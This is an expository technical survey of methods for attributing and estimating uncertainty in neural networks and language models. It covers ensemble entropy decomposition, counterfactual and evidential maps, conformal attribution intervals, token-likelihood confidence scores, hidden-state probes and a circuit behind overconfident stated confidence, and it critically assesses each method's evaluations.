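A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Engineers often approximate it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starts, and average their probabilities. With *p<sub>s</sub>* as the probabilities from network *s* and *p̄* as their average, the entropy *H* splits in two:

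$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H[p_s]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H[p_s]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and appears as disagreement between the networks. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. If two networks each give two classes a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their average prediction, is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average and the total are the same, but 0.37 nats of the total is epistemic.

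Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, trace any of these quantities back to the pixels. Their method, UA-Backprop, has three steps:

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. Class *i* contributes −*p̄<sub>i</sub>* log *p̄<sub>i</sub>* to the total and the average of −*p<sub>s,i</sub>* log *p<sub>s,i</sub>* to the aleatoric part. The difference is its epistemic share.
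2. In each network, pass every class's share back to the logits, with the largest part going to that class's own logit.
3. Compute a saliency map for each logit, scale it to add up to one, multiply it by the logit's share, add up the results and average over the networks.

In the example where the networks disagree, each class receives 0.18 of the epistemic uncertainty. The pixel scores add up to the uncertainty because every step rescales its shares to ensure it, so this completeness is not evidence that the uncertainty was attributed to the right pixels. The scores are also never negative, so the map cannot show which parts of an image make the network more certain.

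Wang and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the highest-scoring pixels and recording the largest fall in epistemic uncertainty as more pixels were blurred. The table gives the share of uncertainty removed by blurring up to 5% of the pixels. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and Blur IG is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred copy of the image.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
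|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.302 | 0.758 |
| Gradient | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.276 | 0.705 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.827 | 0.270 | 0.773 |
| Blur IG | 0.515 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.896 |

UA-Backprop had the best average across these results and a second set with up to 2% of pixels blurred, but Blur IG beat it on three of the four datasets in the first set. Blur IG may benefit from using blur to represent missing evidence, as the test does. Picard and colleagues found the same effect in deletion tests. Lower uncertainty also doesn't mean that the answer improved, since the networks can agree on a wrong class after blurring.

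Wang and colleagues also retrained networks on small sets of 500 to 4,000 images, using the uncertainty maps to decide which regions to emphasise. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 51.4%, and the average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from 2.096 to 1.968. Maps from integrated gradients gave most of this benefit, with an average accuracy of 50.7% and an average negative log-likelihood of 1.989.

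### Changes that would make the network certain

*Getting a CLUE* (2020) introduced a counterfactual method, which looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the network certain. CLUE needs a generative model, a second network that can turn a short list of numbers *z* into an image *g*(*z*). It searches for the *z* that minimises

$$H\bigl(y \mid g(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(g(z),\, x_0\bigr)$$

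The first term is the uncertainty of the prediction for the new image, and the second is the distance between that image and the original, *x*₀. Subtracting one image from the other gives the map. If a handwritten digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, the search might close the gap at the top, and the map would mark that gap. In a user study, people predicted a network's behaviour better after seeing such changes.

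The same digit could also become a clear 4 if the gap were wider. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore searches within a fixed distance of the original, measured in the space of *z*, and returns a varied set of changes. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that optimises for variety directly and another that summarises changes across many inputs. CLUE shows what would remove the uncertainty, but the resulting answer may be wrong, because neither a clear 4 nor a clear 9 shows which digit the writer meant.

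In Wang and colleagues' blurring test, CLUE removed 87% of the uncertainty on MNIST but only 15% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of generating complex images. The test may also understate CLUE's ability, because it only blurs the existing pixels, while CLUE proposes specific new values for them.

For medical data, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses reconstruction instead of a search. A model reconstructs the patient's record, and the error for each feature is that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. A second version multiplies the error by the feature's importance to the prediction, so an odd value adds little uncertainty if the prediction hardly depends on it.

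### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A network may give two classes equal probability because it recognises nothing in the image or because it has found strong evidence for both. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, separate these cases with an evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence *e<sub>k</sub>* for each of *K* classes instead of a logit. The evidence determines a belief *b<sub>k</sub>* in each class and a remainder *u*, called vacuity:

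$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to one. With two classes and no evidence, *S* is 2 and the vacuity is 1. With evidence of 49 for each class, *S* is 100, each belief is 0.49 and the vacuity is 0.02. Each class has a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Jeong and colleagues use the term dissonance for the conflict between the two beliefs in the second case.

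To locate vacuity in the image, they compute a saliency map *A<sub>k</sub>* for each class, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and subtract the belief-weighted maps from 1 at each location *ℓ*:

$$u(\ell) = 1 - \sum_k b_k A_k(\ell)$$

The dissonance map compares every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. For classes *i* and *j*, its formula multiplies how similar the two saliency scores are, how large they are on average, and how large the two beliefs are on average. The first two factors multiply out to the smaller of the two scores:

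$$D_{ij}(\ell) = \min\bigl(A_i(\ell),\, A_j(\ell)\bigr)\cdot\frac{b_i + b_j}{2}$$

For one photograph of a cat, the network assigned a belief of 0.35 to "cat" and 0.37 to "dog", with a vacuity of 0.28. If the cat and dog maps scored 0.8 and 0.6 on the face, and 0.9 and 0.1 on a paw, the dissonance would be 0.22 on the face and 0.04 on the paw. In the actual map, the dissonance was concentrated on the face and upper body.

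The vacuity map is harder to interpret. Vacuity is 0.50 on the suggested face but 1 on blank wallpaper that no class map marks, even though it is 0.28 for the whole image. The formula cannot give any location a value lower than the whole image's. The map is close to an inverted saliency map, and it marks whatever the network does not use, including background that has no bearing on the network's uncertainty.

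The dissonance map can miss a conflict between different parts of an image. For a photograph of the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist above it, the network divided its belief between "parachute" (0.47) and "church" (0.33) because it had no class for statues. The formula gives a high score only where the class maps overlap, and here they overlapped little because the evidence for the two classes lay on different objects. The overall vacuity was 0.21, and a value that low was little indication that the network had no class for the statue.

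Jeong and colleagues tested the maps on four standard image collections and a set of brain scans, comparing the effect of removing the highest-scoring pixels first with that of removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. For dissonance, the average difference was 0.09 to 0.14 in the expected direction, depending on the attribution method. For vacuity, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first had the larger effect, by 0.17 to 0.23. An inverted saliency map should produce the vacuity result whether or not it locates uncertainty.

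The choice of images weakens the test further. Jeong and colleagues used correctly classified images and, within each class, selected those with the highest belief, where the network was least unsure. Only five MNIST digits and 33 brain scans had any dissonance to test. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that their method spreads the beliefs for the whole image over the pixels. A dog's face shown alone might get a belief of 0.9 and its half-hidden body 0.3, but measuring this would take a separate run of the network for each region.

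### What controls the sharpness of a language model's prediction

A language model predicts the next token from its final hidden state *y*, a vector that summarises the text so far. Multiplying *y* by a fixed matrix *W* gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, split this vector into its length ‖*y*‖ and its direction *ŷ*:

$$z = Wy = \lVert y\rVert\, W\hat y = \beta\,\hat z$$

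The direction fixes the relative sizes of the logits, *ẑ*, and the length *β* multiplies them all. The length therefore acts as an inverse temperature, since multiplying *ẑ* by *β* is the same as dividing it by a temperature of 1/*β*. If the length is 10 and *ẑ* is 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02 for three tokens, the logits are 3.0, 2.0 and 0.2, as in the earlier three-class example. Halving the length to 5 then has the same effect as temperature scaling with *T* = 2 in that example.

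Temperature Scope, one of the paper's three methods, scores each input token by the gradient of this length. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the vector that represents token *t*, the score is

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{\partial \beta}{\partial x_t} \Bigr\rVert = \lVert \hat y^{\top} J_t \rVert, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

This score is the most that a tiny change of fixed size to *x<sub>t</sub>* could change *β*. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. The score is the length of a gradient, so it has no sign, and a high value does not show whether the token made the prediction sharper or flatter.

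Liu and colleagues link the length to entropy by holding *ẑ* fixed and changing only *β*. The probability of token *i* is then *e<sup>βẑ<sub>i</sub></sup>*/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

$$H(\beta) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z] + \log Z$$

As *β* changes, log *Z* changes at the rate 𝔼[*ẑ*], and 𝔼[*ẑ*] changes at a rate equal to the variance of *ẑ*. Differentiating therefore gives

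$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\mathbb{E}[\hat z] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z) + \mathbb{E}[\hat z] = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)$$

Entropy always falls as the length grows, unless all the logits are equal. In the three-token example, increasing the length from 10 to 11 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.69. By the chain rule, the gradient for each input token is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_t} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)\,\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial x_t} \qquad (\hat z \text{ fixed})$$

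The factor in front is the same for every token, so ranking tokens by their effect on the length also ranks them by their effect on entropy. When a model's numerical forecast follows a bell curve, its variance is proportional to 1/*β*, so doubling the length halves the variance.

The weak point is the condition that *ẑ* stays fixed, because changing a token in a real prompt usually also changes the direction of *y*, and with it the entropy. Direction may even affect the entropy more than length does. Liu and colleagues measure *y* after the model's final normalisation, which in these models sets every vector to the same length and then multiplies its entries by fixed learned factors. The length of *y* can therefore vary only because these factors stretch some directions more than others. Differentiating the entropy itself would include the effects of both length and direction.

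The other two methods use different directions in place of *ŷ*. Semantic Scope uses the row of *W* for a chosen token, which gives an ordinary gradient map of that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to *y* alters the whole distribution most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That direction is the leading eigenvector of

$$F = W^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\bigr)W$$

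On average, it accounts for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity. Adding up to 255 more directions improved the test results only slightly.

### The ablation test and its limits

Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six language models and two datasets of 1,000 passages each. In LAMBADA, the model must use the wider context to predict the last word of a story. In IWSLT2017, it must predict the last word of an English translation from German. They replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table summarizes this fall as a score, where higher is better. The baseline column shows the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input.

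| Model and dataset | Best baseline | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT2017 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT2017 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT2017 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
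| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT2017 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT2017 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The better of Temperature and Fisher Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 settings. On translation, the comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients did better for Gemma-3 4B. Many of the gains are small, and the researchers chose the better scope in each setting using the same passages they tested it on. When they replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, a scope ranked first or tied for first in all 12 settings, though the methods performed almost equally on Gemma-3 1B.

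These two methods did surprisingly well, given that the baselines use the correct word and neither of these methods does. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. But the experiment measures only the probability of one word. A test of Temperature Scope's own claim would measure whether removing the tokens it ranks highest changes the entropy most.

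The method also does not show whether a prediction's sharpness is justified. Temperature scaling could calibrate an overconfident model without changing *y*, so every Temperature Scope score would stay the same. Liu and colleagues mention calibration only as a subject for future work.

In one example, LLaMA was asked to continue a series of numbers from a random walk, in which earlier patterns don't help predict the next step. Temperature Scope gave high scores to an earlier fall in the series that resembled the most recent one. The map may correctly show that the model's confidence depended on this resemblance, but only someone who knew how the series was made could tell that the resemblance was a coincidence.

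### Averaging over the words a prompt could have contained

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use a language model's probabilities without any gradients. For a prompt *p* and a response *r*, the score of the token at position *μ* is

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without the value of } p_\mu)}$$

The denominator averages the probability of the response over every token that could appear at that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.15 on average, the score is log 4, or 1.39. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens there.

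Shilpika and colleagues also compute the entropy of each position in the prompt given the rest of the text. This measures how easily another token could replace the one in the prompt, not how unsure the model is of its answer. In tests with eight models and seven prompts, tokens with scores near zero usually had low entropy, meaning the rest of the text already implied them. The older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were exceptions, which the researchers interpret as a sign of incomplete training. With one small Llama model, the label "Passage" in a prompt contained a token with a negative score, and replacing the label with "Sentence" produced a more coherent response.

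### How much a map varies between networks

The simplest way to measure the uncertainty of a map is to compute it many times. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used ensembles and three methods that add randomness to a single network, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons in each run. For each pixel, they calculated the mean score, the standard deviation, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If five networks score a pixel at 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.49, the coefficient is 0.03. Scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 have the same mean but a coefficient of 0.61. The coefficient is unreliable when the mean is close to zero, because small differences then produce a very large ratio.

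Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro judged that maps from guided backpropagation varied less than maps from integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 and a facial expression dataset, and they describe the guided backpropagation maps as highly confident. This conclusion is risky because guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation test. A method that mostly traces the edges in an image will give similar maps for every network in an ensemble, even if the networks work very differently.

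The standard deviation alone is also a poor warning sign, because it tends to be large wherever the scores are large. For trucks in CIFAR-10, deleting pixels in order of their mean score across an ensemble's guided backpropagation maps gave an area under the curve of 0.62, and deleting them in order of standard deviation gave 0.59. The pixels with the most variable scores were therefore about as important to the network as those with the highest scores.

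Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, use the coefficient of variation to estimate risk at each pixel, for classifiers meant to help surgeons remove tumours. They argue that overconfident predictions lead to overconfident maps, and that a single map cannot show this overconfidence.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

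The spread of an ensemble's maps comes with no guarantee. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct intervals that do have one, using a technique related to conformal prediction, which sets error bars from the errors a method made on examples with known answers. Nobody knows the correct attribution for real data, so they generate artificial examples:

1. Train a network on the real data and compute its attributions.
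2. Draw a random network from a prior, a chosen distribution over possible networks, and use it to give the real inputs new labels.
3. Train a second network on these labels, and measure the distance between its attributions and those of the network that made the labels.
4. Repeat this many times. With 99 repetitions and a target of 95%, take the 95th smallest distance as the margin.
5. Report every attribution within that margin of the one from step 1.

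The guarantee applies to the attribution of the true model, which gives the actual probability of each outcome for every input. It does not apply to the attribution of the trained network, whose integrated gradients can be computed to any accuracy. It holds only on average over networks drawn from the prior, so it may not hold for a particular dataset. A Bayesian version gives the stronger guarantee for the data at hand, but it requires exact samples from the distribution over networks after training. A third version needs no prior and relies on worst-case bounds.

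Marx and colleagues tested the attribution intervals, which had a target coverage of 95%, on artificial data with three features, two of them almost perfectly correlated. The simple method based its intervals on the spread of attributions across refitted models.

| Method | Intervals that contain the true attribution | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spread | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Worst-case bounds | 100% | 3.93 |
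| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |
| Bayesian, prior with wrong mean | 75.1% | 0.86 |
| Conformal, prior with wrong mean | 98.7% | 1.06 |

The simple spread missed the true attribution half the time, which is a reason not to treat an ensemble's spread as an error bar. The conformal intervals remained valid under a wrong prior in this test, but their guarantee still depends on the prior, and a sensible prior for a neural network's weights is hard to choose. On MNIST, the intervals shrank quickly as the training set grew and were negligible with 10,000 digits.

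*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) lists other approaches, including conformal indicators for individual features or whole explanations, and the related technique of Venn prediction for calibrating attributions. Sarpong and Commey consider the underlying question still open: if an attribution should be a distribution instead of a single set of scores, what does the distribution for each feature mean?

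### Whether uncertain maps go with wrong answers

A narrow interval around an attribution does not make the prediction reliable. Even the true model is wrong in about three in ten of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.70, however precisely researchers know its attributions. A wide interval does not imply a mistake, because networks that rely on different thermometers, as in the earlier example, have very different attributions but can all give the same correct answer. Marx and colleagues measured the coverage and width of their intervals, but not whether wide intervals accompanied errors.

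The closest evidence is about uncertain predictions, which are not always wrong. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random noise to tabular data and measured how the SHAP scores were split between the real columns and the noise. The models were random forests and logistic regressions. The noise columns received a much larger share when epistemic uncertainty was high, which the paper links to less stable explanations. The scores may still have been faithful, since a model with little relevant training data may use the noise.

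Confident mistakes are harder to detect because the networks in an ensemble can share a fault. If every network has learned to recognise huskies by the snow, all of them could confidently mistake a wolf in a snowfield for a husky, and their maps would be similar.

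## Internal signals of confidence in language models

An image classifier assigns each class a probability, and the largest one serves as its confidence. A language model generates an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token, but it doesn't assign one to the whole answer being correct. Researchers therefore have to construct a confidence score. They can combine the token probabilities, train a second model to estimate confidence from the first model's internal activations, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

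### Sequence likelihood

Sequence likelihood takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the token probabilities anyway. If an answer has *T* tokens and the model gave token *t* a probability of *p<sub>t</sub>*, the score is the geometric mean:

$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a product of 0.432, and the cube root of that product gives a score of 0.76. Without the root, long answers would score low just because they multiply more probabilities together.

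In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested sequence likelihood as a confidence score on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-5.5 to write questions from passages in technical documents and encyclopedia articles, and the models answered from memory. An answer counted as right if it contained the phrase recorded from the passage. Across five combinations of model and document collection, sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 and an ECE of 0.49 to 0.72. It ranked right answers above wrong ones moderately well, but its values were far from the share of answers that were right.

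Much of the ECE comes from the models' low accuracy. In one analysis of 2,860 questions, Llama 3.1's confidence score averaged 0.648, but only 7.3% of its answers were right. The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so it was at least 0.575, however well the score ranked the answers. Accuracy did rise with the score, from 1.0% in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to 24.1% in the highest.

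Lee and colleagues caution that sequence likelihood does not estimate the probability of being right, and they use the ECE only to describe the likelihood's scale. A token's probability measures how likely the model was to write that token next. Once a model has written the first part of a wrong surname, the remaining parts may follow with near certainty and raise the sequence's likelihood. A right answer can have a low likelihood because the model could have phrased it in several ways.

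The figures also depend on how the researchers judged and collected the answers. When they scored answers by word overlap instead, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.72. A faulty prompt template made Llama's answers about technical documents run on to the length limit. Correcting the template lowered the AUROC for those questions from 0.649 to 0.602 and the ECE from 0.686 to 0.487.

Rescaling the finished score can reduce the ECE but cannot change the ranking. Lee and colleagues tested rescaling the token probabilities before combining them, which can change the ranking. The AUROC improved in no tests at *T* = 0.5, only five of 13 at *T* = 2 and only four of 13 at *T* = 5. Other scores from the same pass through the model, such as the lowest token probability, did about as well as sequence likelihood.

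The researchers also used the score to decide whether to answer from memory, answer from a retrieved passage, or decline. On the technical documents, this policy answered 81% of the questions with 72.5% accuracy, while always using retrieval answered all of them with 80.6% accuracy. This is not strong evidence against the score, because even a perfect score could hardly have improved on always using retrieval. Depending on the model, memory was right and retrieval wrong on only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions.

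### Concentrating on the doubtful tokens

Averaging over tokens can hide the one token that decides whether an answer is right. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the length-normalized sequence likelihood is 0.88. It rises to 0.97 if there are 49 tokens at 0.99 instead of nine. Code revisions are an extreme case, because most of the output copies existing code and a single edit can decide whether the program works.

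In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores that focus on low-probability tokens. They gave 14 models three tasks: fixing bugs, repairing security flaws, and revising code to address a reviewer's comments. Their simplest score is the lowest probability of any token. Another averages the *K* lowest probabilities, with *K* set at the point where the sorted probabilities level off.

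Attention-weighted uncertainty also averages the probabilities of *K* tokens but uses attention to choose them. It ranks each token by

$$u_t = w_t\,(1 - p_t), \qquad w_t = 1 + \sum_{j \ge t} \tilde{A}_{j,t}$$

where *Ã<sub>j,t</sub>* is the attention that the token at position *j* pays to token *t*, calculated by attention rollout. The idea is that doubt about a token matters more if the rest of the revision builds on it. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and receives a total attention of 0.2, while another has a probability of 0.6 and receives 1.5. Their values of *u<sub>t</sub>* are 0.6 and 1.0, so with *K* = 1 the method picks the token at 0.6. The final average uses plain probabilities, which means that attention affects only the choice of tokens. Attention is also an unreliable guide to how much one token contributes to another.

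Lin and colleagues measure discrimination with Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of answers a score puts in the right and the wrong order. If a share *q* of the answers is right and no two scores are equal, it is related to the AUROC by

$$\tau_b \approx (2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{2q(1-q)}$$

For bug fixing, judged by an exact match with the reference solution, the lowest token probability ranked answers better (τ of 0.26 to 0.45) than scores averaged over the whole revision (0.13 to 0.39). For a model that gets a third of its fixes right, these ranges correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.84 and 0.60 to 0.79. For revisions that respond to reviewers' comments, the whole-revision averages ranked answers better, with τ of 0.32 to 0.49, compared with 0.25 to 0.48 for the scores based on doubtful tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that a comment often allows several good revisions,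 so a low token probability may reflect a choice between them rather than a mistake.

They calibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *w* and *β*, to labelled examples and converts a score *c* into the probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*wc* + *β*)</sup>). The table gives the range of results across the 14 models, with answers again judged by exact match. "Bins in use" is the number of confidence ranges, out of ten of equal width, that contain any answers.

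| Score | Bug fixing: ECE | Bug fixing: bins in use | Reviewers' comments: ECE | Reviewers' comments: bins in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.02–0.11 | 1–3 | 0.11–0.31 | 1–3 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.04–0.07 | 5–9 | 0.06–0.21 | 2–7 |
| Average of *K* lowest | 0.04–0.08 | 5–7 | 0.06–0.25 | 2–5 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.03–0.08 | 4–7 | 0.05–0.25 | 2–5 |

A low ECE means little when a model's confidence scores fall into only a few bins, because nearly constant confidence can't show which answers are wrong. Platt scaling of sequence likelihood put all of a model's answers in one bin for three models on bug fixing and six on reviewers' comments. The ECE column omits those models.

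Attention added little to the plain average of the *K* lowest probabilities. It reduced the expected calibration error for six models on bug fixing and for three on reviewers' comments, mostly by 0.01 or 0.02. The lowest token probability, which ignores attention, was the best score overall.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe can use information that never reaches the token probabilities. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that write out long reasoning before answering. Each model made 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems. The main probe is a small transformer trained on right and wrong attempts to predict whether the final answer is right. It reads the model's hidden states (its internal vectors for the tokens) at layers 23 and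 24, once per reasoning step.

On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with a classifier that saw only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. This classifier reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The difference was reliably above zero but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for counting the probe as using the hidden states.

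Adding the probe's score to the text-only classifier raised its AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contain information that the classifier's eleven features miss. That information may still be in the text, where a stronger model reading the full reasoning might find it. A fault in the data could also have lowered the probe's performance. The software read hidden states from slightly too early in the text, and for about half of the attempts, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

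The probe was much better calibrated than its discrimination might suggest, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one. Comparing these values with the ECE of raw sequence likelihood would be unfair, because the probe was trained on labelled answers to similar problems. A low ECE was also easy to achieve, because a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy (about 80% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger one) would have had an ECE near zero.

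The probe was well calibrated but missed most mistakes at a confidence cut-off of 0.5. To see which ones, Subhnil and colleagues had the models restart from many points in each wrong attempt and checked whether any continuation reached the right answer. For the larger model, the probe missed 80% of attempts that were hopeless from the start, 81% of those that became hopeless at one particular step, and 47% of those that could still have succeeded from every point tested. A differently trained probe on the same hidden states reversed the order of the last two groups, so this pattern depends on the training method.

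They also trained probes to find the step at which an attempt became hopeless, and compared them with a rule that always picks a step the same fraction of the way through the reasoning. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task came within two steps of the correct step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. An average of five probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training settings. The labels were noisy because they came from 4 to 16 restarts per point, so the hidden states may contain more information about the location than these probes could recover.

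### Tracing stated confidence to a circuit

Users of a chatbot usually cannot see token probabilities or hidden states, but they can ask how confident it is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, to answer questions from three factual collections and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The ECE was between 0.17 and 0.57.

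To find which parts of the models produce the high numbers, Zhao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the connections between components instead of to the input:

1. Take a question that the model answered wrongly and make a second prompt in which the correct answer replaces the model's own.
2. Measure the model's leaning towards high confidence before it writes a number. The measure, TSLD, is the average logit of six high numbers, from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six low ones, from 0 to 30.
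3. Keep the questions for which the replacement sharply lowers TSLD.
4. Score each connection from a component *a*, such as an attention head, to a later component *b*:

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \bigl(o_a^{\text{own}} - o_a^{\text{replaced}}\bigr)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TSLD}}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_b}\right|_{x_k}$$

5. Add up the scores of the connections at each component and average over the questions.

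Here *o<sub>a</sub>* is the output of *a* for each prompt, in<sub>*b*</sub> is the input to *b*, and the points *x<sub>k</sub>* lie between the two prompts' internal activity. The baseline is the prompt with the replaced answer, and *m* is 5. TSLD is a reasonable substitute for the stated number, since changes in the two correlated at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

In Qwen, nearly all of the highest-scoring components were feed-forward blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several feed-forward blocks, some of which were in the first few layers. At least eight of Qwen's top ten components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the others, and Llama's lists overlapped to a similar degree.

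Zhao and colleagues then tested the scores by intervening on the connections. Keeping only the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, preserved more than 70% of the difference in TSLD between the two prompts. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of TSLD. The researchers also replaced the outputs of individual components with their outputs for the other prompt. TSLD fell when they did this to later components but did not change for several of Llama's early ones, so they concluded that the circuit lies mainly in the middle and late layers. However, they made these replacements only at the last position of the prompt, where both versions contain the same token. The early components may affect TSLD at earlier positions, where the answer's tokens are.

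One control experiment explains why inserting the correct answer lowers confidence. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", and the researchers tried four kinds of replacement. The table gives the average results for Qwen on one collection of questions.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in TSLD | Top-ten components shared with the original circuit |
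|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell about as much for "priest" as for "politician", so the circuit responds to whether the answer is the model's own and hardly at all to whether it is right. Some drop is reasonable, since the model had reason to prefer its own answer to any replacement. But because the circuit hardly responds to correctness, the model could not use the circuit to identify which of its own answers to doubt.

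### Changing the circuit to improve calibration

Zhao and colleagues next changed the ten highest-scoring components while the model stated its confidence. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average over the prompts with replaced answers. In steering, they subtracted part of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table compares the resulting ECE with the ECE after standard corrections to the stated numbers.

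| Model and questions | Before | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.374 | 0.103 |

Both interventions reduced the ECE in every case, which is further evidence that these components affect stated confidence. Platt scaling, which does not use the circuit, achieved a lower ECE than either intervention, even though the steering column shows results for the strength that worked best on the evaluated questions. Zhao and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform such corrections.

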